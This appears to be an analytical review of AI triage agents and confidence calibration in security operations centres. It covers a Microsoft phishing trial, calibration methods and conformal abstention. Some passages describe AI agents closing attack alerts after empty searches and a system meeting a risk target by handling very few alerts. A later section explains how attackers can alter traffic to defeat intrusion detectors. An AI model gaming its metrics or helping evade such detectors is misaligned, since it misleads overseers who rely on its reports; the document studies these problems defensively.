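In Bono's main result, the agent let analysts find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work. That figure applies when the agent makes no mistakes, 11.8% of emails are malicious, and analysts read only the emails the agent flags. If 80% of the emails the agent flags are malicious, it flags 80% of all malicious emails, and 20% of emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent marks as harmless, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations.

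In the experiment itself, the aided group read all 25 emails, and Bono worked out afterwards what would have happened if they had skipped the "harmless" ones. Reading everything, they finished 11% sooner than the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference. They did divide their time differently, spending 53% longer on each malicious email. (The paper gives about 2 to 3 seconds per email, but these must be minutes, since nobody could examine links and attachments that fast.)

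Because the aided group read everything, the trial can show how analysts responded to each kind of verdict:

| AI verdict | Errors by aided analysts | Errors by unaided analysts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% | −6 points (not significant) |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% | +6 points (not significant) |
| "Harmless", correct | 14% | 35% | −21 points |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% | +29 points |

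Unaided analysts wrongly called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious. A correct "harmless" verdict prevented most of those false alarms, which was the main way the verdicts improved accuracy. But a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss a malicious email.

The table also shows evidence of under-reliance. Aided analysts overruled 14% of correct "harmless" verdicts, or two to three emails per queue. Each queue had only one wrong "harmless" verdict, which caused about 0.3 extra mistakes. Like the cadets and the public, analysts in this trial therefore rejected good advice more often than they were misled by bad advice. But rejecting good advice usually risked a false alarm, while being misled by bad advice meant missing an attack.

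### Whether analysts rubber-stamp the verdicts

Bono writes in his abstract that analysts were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts. In the discussion he drops the qualification and writes that they do not simply rubber-stamp agent verdicts. The claim in the abstract is reasonable, but the broader one does not hold. Ten of the 11 malicious emails were also shown with a wrong "harmless" verdict, so the sets with correct and wrong verdicts were almost identical. Aided analysts missed 12% of these emails when the agent called them malicious and 46% when it called them harmless. Unaided analysts, who saw no verdict, missed 18% and 17% of the same two sets.

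Bono acknowledges that analysts were less diligent about "harmless" verdicts, and argues that showing them to analysts therefore has little benefit. But aided analysts still recognised 54% of the planted attacks, all of which would have got through if the agent had closed those emails on its own.

Even for "malicious" verdicts, the trial does not prove that analysts judge independently. Each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the trial compares about 30 errors by 56 people with 25 errors by 52. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points fewer errors with the AI to 24 points more, so the trial could have missed a substantial amount of rubber-stamping. Wrong "harmless" verdicts raised errors by 29 points and wrong "malicious" ones by 6, but by a rough calculation the difference between these effects falls just short of significance at the 5% level. The trial clearly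 shows that analysts over-relied on "harmless" verdicts, but it does not establish how much they over-relied on "malicious" ones.

There is a plausible reason to expect a difference, though. The agent explains a "malicious" verdict by pointing to something an analyst can check quickly, such as a link in a fake DocuSign notice that leads to the wrong domain. For a "harmless" verdict, it mostly reports that it found no evidence of phishing, and the analyst would have to repeat the search to check that properly. Analysts who accept this explanation may be making the same mistake as the AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues studied, which treated an empty search result as grounds for closing an alert.

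### How far the trial can be trusted

The verdicts may not explain all of the 29 points. In the aided group, the email with the wrong "harmless" verdict always came after all the emails the agent had flagged, between sixth and twenty-fifth, while in the control group it could come anywhere. Analysts may have grown tired or careless by the later emails, especially if they noticed that the malicious ones had come first. The third group saw the emails in the same order but without the verdicts, so its error rates would separate the two explanations, but Bono does not report them for each kind of email.

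The planted errors may also exaggerate the problem. Unaided analysts recognised 83% of the emails behind the wrong "harmless" verdicts, so most of these emails were not especially deceptive. An AI's natural mistakes probably involve more emails that also fool people. Unaided analysts would do worse on those emails, so the AI would do less additional harm. Natural mistakes may also come with explanations that an alert reader can reject, whereas Bono made sure the planted explanations did not obviously conflict with the email.

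Other features of the trial could make it understate the problem. Bono had just told the analysts how often the agent was wrong, and they worked with it for a single session of about an hour. An analyst who has used such an agent for a year and rarely caught a mistake may check less carefully. The effect of working under pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites one experiment in which people depended more on automation when short of time and another in which they depended on it less.

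Microsoft sells the agent, and one of its employees designed the trial and wrote the paper. This is a good reason to be cautious about the headline figure, which depends on favourable assumptions. It is less reason to doubt the 29 points, since a company has little incentive to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. The abstract includes the 6.5-fold gain but not the missed attacks, so anyone who reads only the abstract would get a much better impression of the results.

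The trial is also less reassuring about missed attacks than Bono suggests. He calculated the analysts' recall by assuming they would read only what the agent flagged. With the agent's accuracy set at 80%, recall was 0.70 for aided analysts and 0.79 for unaided analysts. Adjusting for experience reduced the gap to 4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.497). Bono concludes from this and the improvement in precision that the productivity gain does not reduce protection.

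But a non-significant difference in a trial this small does not show that there is no difference. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better. Bono's research question was whether recall would stay within about 3 points of the unaided level, and the interval is too wide to tell. Some loss is also to be expected. If the agent finds 80% of the malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, recall is 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70, and even perfect analysts could not raise it above 0.80.

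### When the aid does more harm than good

Aided analysts did better than unaided ones when a "harmless" verdict was correct and worse when it was wrong, so whether the verdicts helped overall depends on how often they are wrong. Write w for the share of "harmless" verdicts that are wrong and k for the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of a false alarm. The aid does more good than harm as long as

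21 × (1 − w) > 29 × k × w

The left side is the benefit from avoided false alarms and the right side is the cost of extra missed attacks. The two are equal when

w = 21 / (21 + 29k)

| Cost of a missed attack | The aid helps while the share of wrong "harmless" verdicts is below |
|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | 42% |
| 4 times a false alarm | 15% |
| 100 times a false alarm | 0.7% |

In the trial, 5% of "harmless" verdicts were wrong, and the scoring penalised a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm. Under that scoring, the aid was well worth having. With the same error rate, it would do net harm if a missed attack were more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

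For real attacks, the ratio could easily be higher. Suppose a false alarm wastes $30 of an analyst's time, and one in 1,000 missed phishing emails leads to a breach costing $10.22 million, the US average that Casoria and colleagues use. A missed email would cost $10,220 on average, about 340 times as much as a false alarm, and the break-even error rate would fall to 0.2%. Only the breach cost in this example comes from data, and the right ratio for a particular organisation could be far higher or lower.

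Some AI systems would pass even this test. In the first worked example, only one in 1,882 (0.05%) of the AI's "harmless" verdicts was wrong. Other systems would fail much easier tests. Each of the five common agent designs that Tsegai and colleagues tested closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, so at least 8% of its "harmless" verdicts were wrong. If analysts responded to those verdicts as they did in Microsoft's trial, the aid would do harm once a missed attack was more than about 8 times as bad as a false alarm.

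The break-even points are much less certain than they look, partly because the 29 points could plausibly be anything from 13 to 46. If a miss costs 4 times as much as a false alarm, the break-even error rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 29%. The calculation also covers only "harmless" verdicts, so it leaves out any help from the "malicious" ones and any time the AI saves.

A more fundamental objection is that analysts would behave differently if the costs or the error rate changed. People who knew that 42% of an AI's "harmless" verdicts were wrong would surely stop believing them, and people who expected to lose their jobs over a missed attack would read more carefully. The calculation is most reliable for error rates and costs close to those in the trial, so the thresholds of 42% and 0.7% are better read as illustrations.

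The trial's scoring also gave analysts little reason to doubt the agent. Someone who accepted all 20 "harmless" verdicts without reading the emails would have scored 19 points on them. Aided analysts who read the emails averaged about 18.5, and unaided analysts about 15.7. Some of the over-reliance in the trial may therefore have been a sensible response to the rules, since accepting verdicts that are right 95% of the time may be the best policy available even though it sometimes leads to errors.

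That changes as missed attacks become more harmful. With these error rates, and ignoring the time it takes to read emails, accepting every "harmless" verdict unread gives the best results if a miss does less than about 5 times as much harm as a false alarm. Between 5 and 14 times, it is better for analysts to read the emails with the verdicts in view, and above 14 times, to read them without seeing the verdicts. Showing analysts "harmless" verdicts and relying on them to catch the mistakes is therefore a SOC's best option only within a fairly narrow range.

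### Other evidence from security work

Other research on over-reliance among security analysts is much weaker. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (2024) reviews 48 articles on automation in SOCs and its effects on analysts' trust and judgement. It recommends that tools disclose their past reliability, their confidence in each recommendation and the options they rejected. These suggestions are sensible, but displaying confidence may not reduce over-reliance. The paper is a literature review and did not itself measure how often analysts accept wrong verdicts. Its sources on automation bias include a study of aircraft cockpits, where pilots face very different decisions from analysts sorting thousands of alerts.

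According to the review, makers of automated tools compete on low false-positive rates because analysts already have too many alerts. This incentive could make over-reliance more dangerous. A tool can lower its false-positive rate by calling more alerts harmless, but unless it also gets better at telling attacks from harmless activity, more of those verdicts will be wrong. Analysts in Microsoft's trial over-relied on verdicts of this kind.

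Concern about language models often draws on small exploratory studies. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave six security tasks to two groups of master's students, 11 working unaided and 10 who could use any language model. The tasks ranged from recognising phishing to choosing a response to suspicious log entries. The students with a model did better on most tasks. For example, 88% of them correctly judged one legitimate email not to be phishing, compared with 18% of the unaided students.

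Pekaric and colleagues conclude that language models can also increase automation bias, especially in people with low psychological resilience (measured with a short questionnaire), but their data do not establish this. They did not plant wrong advice or record what advice each student received, so they could not tell whether a mistake came from the model or the student. They also do not report assigning students to groups at random, and the unaided group was on average more than four years older.

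The result about resilience is also fragile. Among students with a model, resilience and accuracy were strongly correlated (r = 0.86), but there were only ten of these students. Their resilience scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the correlation depends on differences of about one point on a questionnaire. According to the text, students with a model often applied a defence called redundancy to the wrong threats, but in the accompanying chart all of them matched it to ransomware, which the text describes as a good fit. Pekaric and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it is better treated as a source of hypotheses than as evidence that language models cause over-reliance.

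### Loss of skill

Over-reliance is a mistake about a particular case, whereas loss of skill makes an analyst worse at every case they handle without AI. The usual argument is that AI causes this loss by taking away practice. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder to get* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by working through hundreds of routine alerts. These are the alerts that organisations most want AI to handle. Without that practice, juniors may not be able to tell when the AI is wrong. The problem could grow as their jobs change. In a survey of 534 security and IT leaders by the security startup Strike48, 42% said they were retraining tier 1 analysts to supervise AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*.

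The argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence on whether analysts are losing skills. In Swimlane's survey, 24% of respondents said AI had limited their ability to build skills, while 62% said it was helping them. These are opinions, and people may be poor judges of their own skills, especially skills they no longer use. Job satisfaction doesn't show whether skills are being lost either, since 91% of those who felt held back and 92% of those who felt helped said AI had made their work more satisfying. Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* reports a prediction by the research company Gartner that 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030, but this does not show that the erosion has begun.

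An experiment in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) suggests the opposite. Its 58 participants worked with a language model, 34 on phishing and 24 on detecting intrusions. With the model's help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. They also showed a learning effect when they later worked alone, which suggests that using a model can build skill as well as replace practice, though some of the improvement may have come from practice at the task itself. The study focused on helping non-experts, who have much to learn and little skill to lose, so it provides almost no evidence about how years of AI use would affect an experienced analyst.

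A convincing study would test the same analysts without AI before and after a year or more of using it, and compare them with similar analysts who had not used it. Such a study would also help measure over-reliance, because loss of skill can make over-reliance appear to shrink. Suppose a team's unaided miss rate rises from 17% to 40% over two years, while its miss rate when the AI is wrong stays at 46%. Over-reliance, measured as the difference between the two rates, falls from 29 points to 6. Yet the analysts are no better at catching the AI's mistakes, and they now miss more than twice as many attacks when they work without it.

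## When a model's stated confidence can be believed

The analysts in Microsoft's trial saw "harmless" verdicts with no sign of which ones were doubtful. Many security tools attach a score to each alert, such as a 90% chance that it is an attack. A trustworthy score would let a SOC close the safe alerts automatically and send the doubtful ones to people. Whether people use the score well is a separate question that matters only if the score is right.

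### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model is calibrated if, among all the alerts it gives a particular score, that share really are attacks:

P(attack | score = p) = p, for every score p

If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the alerts it scores at 80% should be attacks. Calibration is a property of groups of alerts. A single alert either is an attack or is not, so one outcome cannot prove that a score of 80% was wrong.

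A calibrated model may still be useless for picking out attacks. A program that gave every alert in the first worked example a score of 1%, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank attacks above harmless alerts. The usual measure of ranking, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless alert. A model that gave every attack 30% and every harmless alert 20% would have a perfect AUC of 1, although both scores would be badly wrong as probabilities.

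A security operations centre with a fixed number of analysts can manage with a model that only ranks alerts well, because the analysts can start at the top of the list and stop when the shift ends. The centre needs calibrated confidence scores to decide which alerts can go unread, how many analysts to hire, or how to compare a 70% from one tool with a 70% from another.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the SOC in the worked example runs its AI for ten days and then establishes the truth about all 20,000 alerts. This AI gives only four different scores, which keeps the table short. Real models give many, which evaluators group into bins.

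| Score | Alerts | Attacks the score implies | Actual attacks | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 190 | 171 | 95 | 50% |
| 60% | 290 | 174 | 58 | 20% |
| 20% | 700 | 140 | 37 | 5.3% |
| 0.01% | 18,820 | 2 | 10 | 0.053% |
| All | 20,000 | 487 | 200 | 1% |

A reliability diagram plots the actual share of attacks against the score, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the top three points fall well below it because the AI overestimates the chance of an attack. At the lowest point, attacks are five times as common as the score implies. A logarithmic scale would show this gap, but here the point appears to sit exactly on the diagonal because both numbers are close to zero.

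Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and actual share, weighted by the number of alerts in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (alerts in bin / all alerts) × |score − actual share|

The overall gap is only 1.5 percentage points because 94% of the weight falls on the alerts the AI closes, nearly all of them harmless. Among the 1,180 alerts it flags, the average gap is 25 points. A good overall score can therefore hide very unreliable confidence on the alerts that matter most.

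The Brier score is the average squared difference between the AI's score for each alert and the outcome, counting an attack as 1 and a harmless alert as 0. An attack scored 90% adds 0.01 to the total and a harmless alert scored 90% adds 0.81, so lower is better. This AI gets 0.0115. The useless program that gives every alert 1% does better, with 0.0099, even though the AI finds 95% of the attacks. If the AI replaced each score with the actual share of attacks in the table, its Brier score would fall by 0.0046 to 0.0069. That 0.0046 is the penalty for bad calibration, and the rest reflects uncertainty that the AI cannot resolve.

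The Brier score rewards good ranking, unlike ECE, which gives the useless program a perfect zero. But errors in very low probabilities barely affect it. Correcting the 0.01% to 0.053% would improve the score by less than 0.000001. A SOC should therefore measure performance at the threshold it uses to make decisions. Ndichu and colleagues recommend evaluating alert filters at a fixed rate of missed attacks, and on alerts that arrived after those used for training.

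### Repairing the scores

Three common repairs leave the model alone and adjust its scores, using labelled alerts that the model did not train on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. One version works on log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

Temperature scaling, a popular way to correct a neural network's confidence scores, divides the log-odds by a single parameter, T. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It replaces the scores in each group with that group's actual share of attacks, and merges two groups if the higher-scored one has a smaller share.

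Fitting each repair to the 20,000 alerts above gives these results:

| Original score | Actual share | Platt | Temperature | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 46% | 86% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 58% | 20% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 6.8% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.053% | 0.035% | 0.057% | 0.053% |

Platt scaling corrects the scores of flagged alerts well but still understates the risk in closed ones, whereas temperature scaling does better on the closed alerts than on the flagged ones. Temperature scaling cannot bring a 90% score below 50%, and it makes the 20% score worse, because it can correct only a model that is too extreme in both directions. Isotonic regression matches the observed attack rates perfectly, but partly because it is tested on the alerts it was fitted to. It can also be dangerously wrong if the labelled sample happens to contain no attacks among the lowest scores,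 because it then sets those scores to exactly 0%, which would justify closing the alerts however large the possible loss.

None of these methods improves a model that ranks alerts badly, and any of them can stop working as attacks and networks change.

### Correcting for the base rate

Calibration is hard in security because attacks are rare. Developers often train and calibrate a classifier on data that contain a far higher share of attacks than a SOC would see, since a model learns little from a handful of examples. Suppose half the alerts in the calibration data are attacks, and the model gives a new alert a well-calibrated 90% chance of being one. In a SOC where 1% of alerts are attacks but the data are otherwise alike, an alert with the same evidence has only about an 8% chance of being an attack.

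The correction is easiest in odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. A score of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. In the calibration data the odds before looking at any evidence were 1 to 1, so the evidence made an attack 9 times as likely relative to a harmless cause. In the SOC, the odds before looking at the evidence are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, and converting back gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 11), or 8.3%. In general, if b is the base rate in the calibration data and c is the base rate in the SOC,

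odds in the SOC = odds from the model × [c / (1 − c)] / [b / (1 − b)]

Counting alerts gives the same answer. If 100 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, and 18% of attacks and 2% of harmless alerts get this score, then 18 attacks and 198 harmless alerts get it. Attacks are therefore 18 of the 216 alerts with this score, or 8.3%.

At the Illinois research facility, where the base rate was 0.01%, the same 90% score would mean about a 0.09% chance of an attack. An analyst in the SOC with a 1% base rate could be 90% sure of an attack only if the model's original score were 99.9%.

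The correction also makes "harmless" verdicts more believable. An original score of 5% falls to 0.053% (odds of 1 to 1,881), which happens to match the share of attacks among the alerts the AI closes in the worked example.

This correction assumes that only the base rate differs, so that attacks produce each score as often in the SOC as in the calibration data, and harmless alerts do too. That is doubtful, because every organisation has its own unusual but legitimate software and habits. If harmless activity produced this score twice as often in the SOC, the 8.3% would fall to 4.3%. The correction is necessary, but a SOC still needs its own labelled alerts to check the result.

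### The price of a review

A calibrated probability allows a SOC to decide whether an alert is worth an analyst's time. It should review the alert when

probability of attack × loss from a missed attack > cost of review

Suppose a review costs $20 and a missed attack costs $50,000. The break-even share of attacks is then 20 / 50,000, or 0.04%, which is one in every 2,500 alerts. In the worked example, the AI closes 1,882 alerts a day and one is an attack, so the share is 0.053%, above break-even. Reviewing them all would cost $37,640 and prevent an expected loss of $45,000, given that analysts recognise 90% of the attacks they review, so on these numbers the AI should not close the alerts without human review.

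The decision depends on hundredths of a percentage point. Automatic closure would look safe if the AI scored these alerts at 0.01%, or at the Platt-scaled 0.035%, but the temperature-scaled 0.057% would call for a review. Data are also scarcest at probabilities this low. Reviewing all 18,820 alerts closed over ten days would take more than 3,100 analyst-hours and turn up ten attacks. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of attacks would run from 0.025% to 0.098%, so even that review would not settle whether the share is low enough for automatic closure. A real SOC knows much less, because nobody reviews most closed alerts.

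The 0.053% risk is an average, so a better policy may also be possible. If 1,500 of the 1,882 alerts had a true risk of 0.01% and the AI could identify them, the SOC could close those and review the other 382, whose average risk would be about 0.22%. But this requires the AI to be calibrated within the group it already considers safest.

Organisations rarely know the loss from a missed attack precisely enough to rely on the line this calculation gives. With the $10,220 loss per missed email from the earlier phishing example, the line would be 0.2%, and automatic closure would be the right choice by a wide margin. A team with fewer than 42 analysts also could not review everything above the line. The calculation is still useful because it shows that automatic closure becomes a mistake here only if a missed attack costs more than about $42,000, and an organisation can judge whether its own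 losses are above or below that figure.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tested a similar rule in a simulation. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, and treated each record as an alert. They calibrated the logistic regression with Platt scaling and the random forest with isotonic regression. They weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which sets the threshold at 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1%. Their rule penalizes a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless.

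| Model | Escalate when | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score is 50% or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score is 70% or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated score is 9.1% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score is 50% or more | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
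| Random forest | Raw score is 70% or more | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated score is 9.1% or more | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The large improvement does not show that calibration helps, because Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrated the scores and lowered the threshold at the same time. Lowering the escalation threshold from 50% to 9.1% would catch many more attacks with almost any scores, and they did not test the lower threshold on the raw scores. They also did not compare their rule with escalating every alert, which would miss no attacks and incur a one-point penalty for each harmless alert. Their additional safety rule escalates any alert with a calibrated score between 45% and 55%, but it can never change a decision because every such alert is already above the 9.1% threshold.

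No analysts took part in Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation. The 70% threshold represents their assumption that people who see uncalibrated confidence will escalate only when it is high. They conclude that misaligned confidence greatly increases missed attacks, but this result follows from that assumption and holds only for logistic regression. With the random forest, the stricter threshold missed only 109 more attacks and slightly reduced the total cost. They have designed a study with 40 participants, which would be a much better test. For now, their simulation provides good evidence that a 50% threshold is a poor choice when missed attacks are costly, but little evidence about calibration.

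### What an agent's confidence is worth

A classifier computes its score, whereas an agent built on a language model can simply write down how confident it is. Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of how useful such statements are, although it was not designed to measure this.

The researchers scored the agents on F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The best of the five common designs, which made up to three searches and answered in one pass, scored 0.744. The worst, which wrote itself questions to check its verdict, used more than six times as much text and scored 0.371.

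The agents also treated empty searches as reassurance, and they generally investigated no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it. One design averaged 0.92 searches that found something before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. The researchers' own three-agent design averaged more before closing (2.78) than before escalating (1.93), and it scored 0.958.

Agreement between agents was not a good substitute for stated confidence. All five common designs agreed to close 879 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, but also 26 of the 225 attacks. If 1% of alerts were attacks, about 0.14% of the alerts they unanimously closed would be attacks, more than three times the 0.04% line. The agents all used the same underlying model, so it is not surprising that they missed some of the same attacks.

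In the three-agent design, the first agent rates its confidence in its verdict from 0 to 1, and the second rates the strength of its challenge. In one case the first agent was 0.95 confident that seven mail logins by one user within three minutes were an attack. The second challenged this with a strength of 0.85, pointing out that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The third agent correctly closed the alert.

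A SOC that sent only strongly challenged alerts to people would have caught none of the system's 19 remaining errors, which included all 7 missed attacks. Challenge strength was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the third agent overturned the verdict, and all 31 reversals were correct. The errors were all among the other 1,216 cases, where challenge strength was at most 0.2.

Tsegai and colleagues did not compare the agents' stated confidence with how often their verdicts were right, so whether the agents are calibrated is unknown. Their instructions tell them to calibrate their confidence and to reserve 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. There is still reason to doubt their calibration, because this ties the number to the strength of an argument, and nobody then fitted it to outcomes. The scale is also too coarse, since an agent that is 0.99 confident an alert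 is harmless leaves a 1% chance of an attack, which is 25 times the 0.04% limit for automatic closure.

A SOC could ignore the stated confidence and rely on the system's measured error rates, corrected for the base rate. In the benchmark, 0.7% of the alerts the three-agent design closed were attacks. At a base rate of 1%, that share would fall to 0.032%, just under the threshold, but the share of escalations that were real attacks would also fall, from 95% to 45%. Tsegai and colleagues also ran the system on a second simulated attack with 337 alerts, where it missed 1 of 20 attack alerts. The same correction gives 0.051%, just over the threshold. The results differ mainly because of one missed alert, so they cannot show whether automatic closure would be acceptable.

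Some alerts are too ambiguous to justify confidence from any system. Three of the attack alerts in the main test came from log lines identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number, and the three-agent design missed all three. Unless the surrounding activity distinguishes such cases, an intermediate probability reflects the evidence better than a verdict does.

### Letting the AI decline to answer

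An AI that is unsure could abstain and pass the alert to an analyst. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes Chow's rule, a classic approach that assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining and has the model answer only when the expected loss from a mistake is below that penalty. The earlier rule for reviewing alerts follows the same logic, and both depend on calibrated probabilities.

Conformal prediction can work with uncalibrated ones. It starts with labelled alerts the model has not trained on, and computes for each one

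surprise = 1 − probability the model gave to the true label

The SOC chooses an acceptable error rate, say 5%, and sorts the surprises from smallest to largest. With n alerts and an error rate of α, the cutoff is the value at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For 200 alerts and 5%, that is the 191st value. For each new alert, the system keeps every label whose surprise is at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7 and the model gives a new alert an 80% chance of being an attack, the label "attack" has a surprise of 0.2 and "harmless" has 0.8, so the system keeps only "attack" and acts on it. If the model gives 60%, the surprises are 0.4 and 0.6, so the system keeps both labels and sends the alert to an analyst.

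The method guarantees that the true label is among those kept at least 95% of the time, on average. This holds however bad the model's probabilities are, though a bad model abstains more often. The guarantee requires the labelled and new alerts to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern.

But the guarantee covers all alerts together, so harmless ones dominate it just as they dominate ECE. At a base rate of 1%, even a system that always answered "harmless" would satisfy a 95% guarantee. Setting a separate cutoff for attacks, using only labelled attacks, fixes this. To bring the share of attacks among closed alerts in the worked example below 0.04%, the AI would have to miss no more than about 3.8% of attacks. The method can set a cutoff for that with as few as 26 labelled attacks, which takes far less work than reviewing thousands of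 closed alerts. However, a SOC's labelled attacks are the ones somebody caught, and they may well look different from the ones it misses.

Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, tested conformal abstention with six open language models on three public datasets, using four error targets. The models had to decide which of up to four attack techniques a network record showed, and the system deferred to an analyst unless it had ruled out all but one. In 65 of the 72 combinations of model, dataset and target, the share of alerts automatically given a wrong label stayed within the target in all five random splits of the data. At the 5% target, the system correctly labelled an average of 83.4% of alerts without human help.

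Abstention reduced risk. Always accepting the model's top answer exceeded the 5% risk target for 6 of the 18 model-dataset pairs, while conformal abstention exceeded it for 2 pairs in at least one split. Abstention added little when the model was already accurate.

Li also points out that a system can meet such a target by doing nothing. The target limits

share of alerts handled automatically × error rate among those alerts

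and the product is small whenever either factor is small. One model, Gemma-2 9B, met the 5% target on one dataset by labelling about 10% of alerts, of which roughly 36% were wrong. A SOC that saw only the overall figure of 3.6% would have a badly mistaken idea of how far to trust an automatic label. Li's solution is to require a minimum level of automation as well. If the system must handle at least 80% of alerts and give a wrong label to no more than 5% of all alerts, then at most 6.25% of its labels can be wrong.

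These results do not cover closing harmless alerts, because Li removed all normal traffic from the tests. The models also read fixed records instead of searching for evidence, so the study does not show how well abstention would work for agents. A 5% target is much too loose for automatic closure when missed attacks are expensive.

### When an attacker chooses the data

The exchangeability assumption is reasonable when nobody is trying to break it, but an attacker can send traffic unlike anything in the calibration data and has good reason to. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tests this by altering features that an attacker can influence, such as the number of packets sent, and checking how often the true label is still among those the system keeps. The target was 95%, but the figure fell to 84–85% on one dataset,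 36–39% on another and 8–9% on the third. These alterations were random, so a deliberate attacker could do more damage.

After calibration on similarly altered traffic, the system again kept the true label about 95% of the time on average on all three datasets, but on one of them it did so by keeping more than four of the five possible labels, which tells the analyst almost nothing. The average also hid serious failures on rare attacks. For some classes, the true label was kept only 48–60% of the time. Using a separate cutoff for each class raised the worst figures to 98% on one dataset and 94% on another.

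This recalibration works only if the SOC can predict how attackers will alter their traffic. When Li simulated an attacker who could see the model's scores and pick the best of 20 alterations, the recalibrated figure dropped to about 87% for one language model and 76–79% for another. A SOC should therefore be careful about who can query its model, because detailed scores also help attackers.

Li's strongest defence is to ignore every feature the attacker can change. On the one dataset where Li tried this, none of the simulated attacks affected the reduced model, whereas the full model's accuracy had fallen from over 99% to between 5% and 12% under attack. On ordinary traffic, the reduced model's accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower than the full model's, which may be acceptable. But the defence depends on the attacker being unable to change the remaining features. One of these is the duration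 of a connection, which a real attacker could change by waiting before closing the connection.

An alternative is to keep adjusting the cutoff as new outcomes arrive. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) drops the usual assumption that data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and studies a system that learns continuously from partial feedback. In a SOC, analysts would label the alerts the AI escalated but almost never the ones it closed, so the feedback would rarely include attacks the AI had wrongly dismissed.

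## Whether showing confidence and reasons leads analysts to rely on AI appropriately

A tool could display how sure the AI is of each verdict, so that analysts know which ones to doubt. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper with no data of its own, recommends showing calibrated probabilities, the reasons for a score and the data behind it. The case for displaying confidence rests on four premises:

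1. The AI's confidence is calibrated.
2. Analysts see it.
3. They understand it, even under time pressure.
4. They check doubtful verdicts more carefully than confident ones.

If these premises hold, analysts should accept fewer wrong verdicts. The first premise, that the confidence shown is calibrated, often fails. A classifier's scores may need correcting for the base rate, and nobody may have checked a language model's stated confidence against its results. But the argument has a gap even when the confidence is calibrated.

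### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose an AI gives 100 "harmless" verdicts on difficult alerts, and 12 are wrong. With no sign of confidence, analysts catch half the errors and miss 6. The tool then labels 80 of the verdicts "high confidence" and 20 "low confidence", and analysts shift their effort accordingly. They now catch 7 in 8 of the errors labelled low confidence, but only 1 in 4 of those labelled high confidence. The result depends on where the errors are:

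| | Most errors have low confidence | Most errors have high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence verdicts that are right | 95% of 80 | 90% of 80 |
| Low-confidence verdicts that are right | 60% of 20 | 80% of 20 |
| Errors with high confidence | 4 | 8 |
| Errors with low confidence | 8 | 4 |
| Errors missed without labels | 6 | 6 |
| Errors missed with labels | 4 | 6.5 |

If "high" and "low" stand for the percentages shown, the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated in both columns. But the labels reduce missed errors by a third in one column and slightly increase them in the other, where most errors are among the high-confidence verdicts, which analysts check less carefully. The argument therefore depends on a fifth premise, that the AI's errors fall mainly among its low-confidence verdicts. Even then, analysts miss more of the high-confidence errors than before (3 instead of 2).

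### What analysts see and understand

Current security products often convey confidence through wording and visual emphasis instead of a probability, and Malamas and Koutras designed their simulated triage tool to resemble them. Participants accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive than when it was hedged, and some mentioned the tone when explaining their decisions. A run of confident recommendations also made them start accepting recommendations automatically sooner. The paper gives no number of participants and no statistical tests, so these findings are only suggestive. But they point to a risk with language models, which can write assertively even when the evidence is weak.

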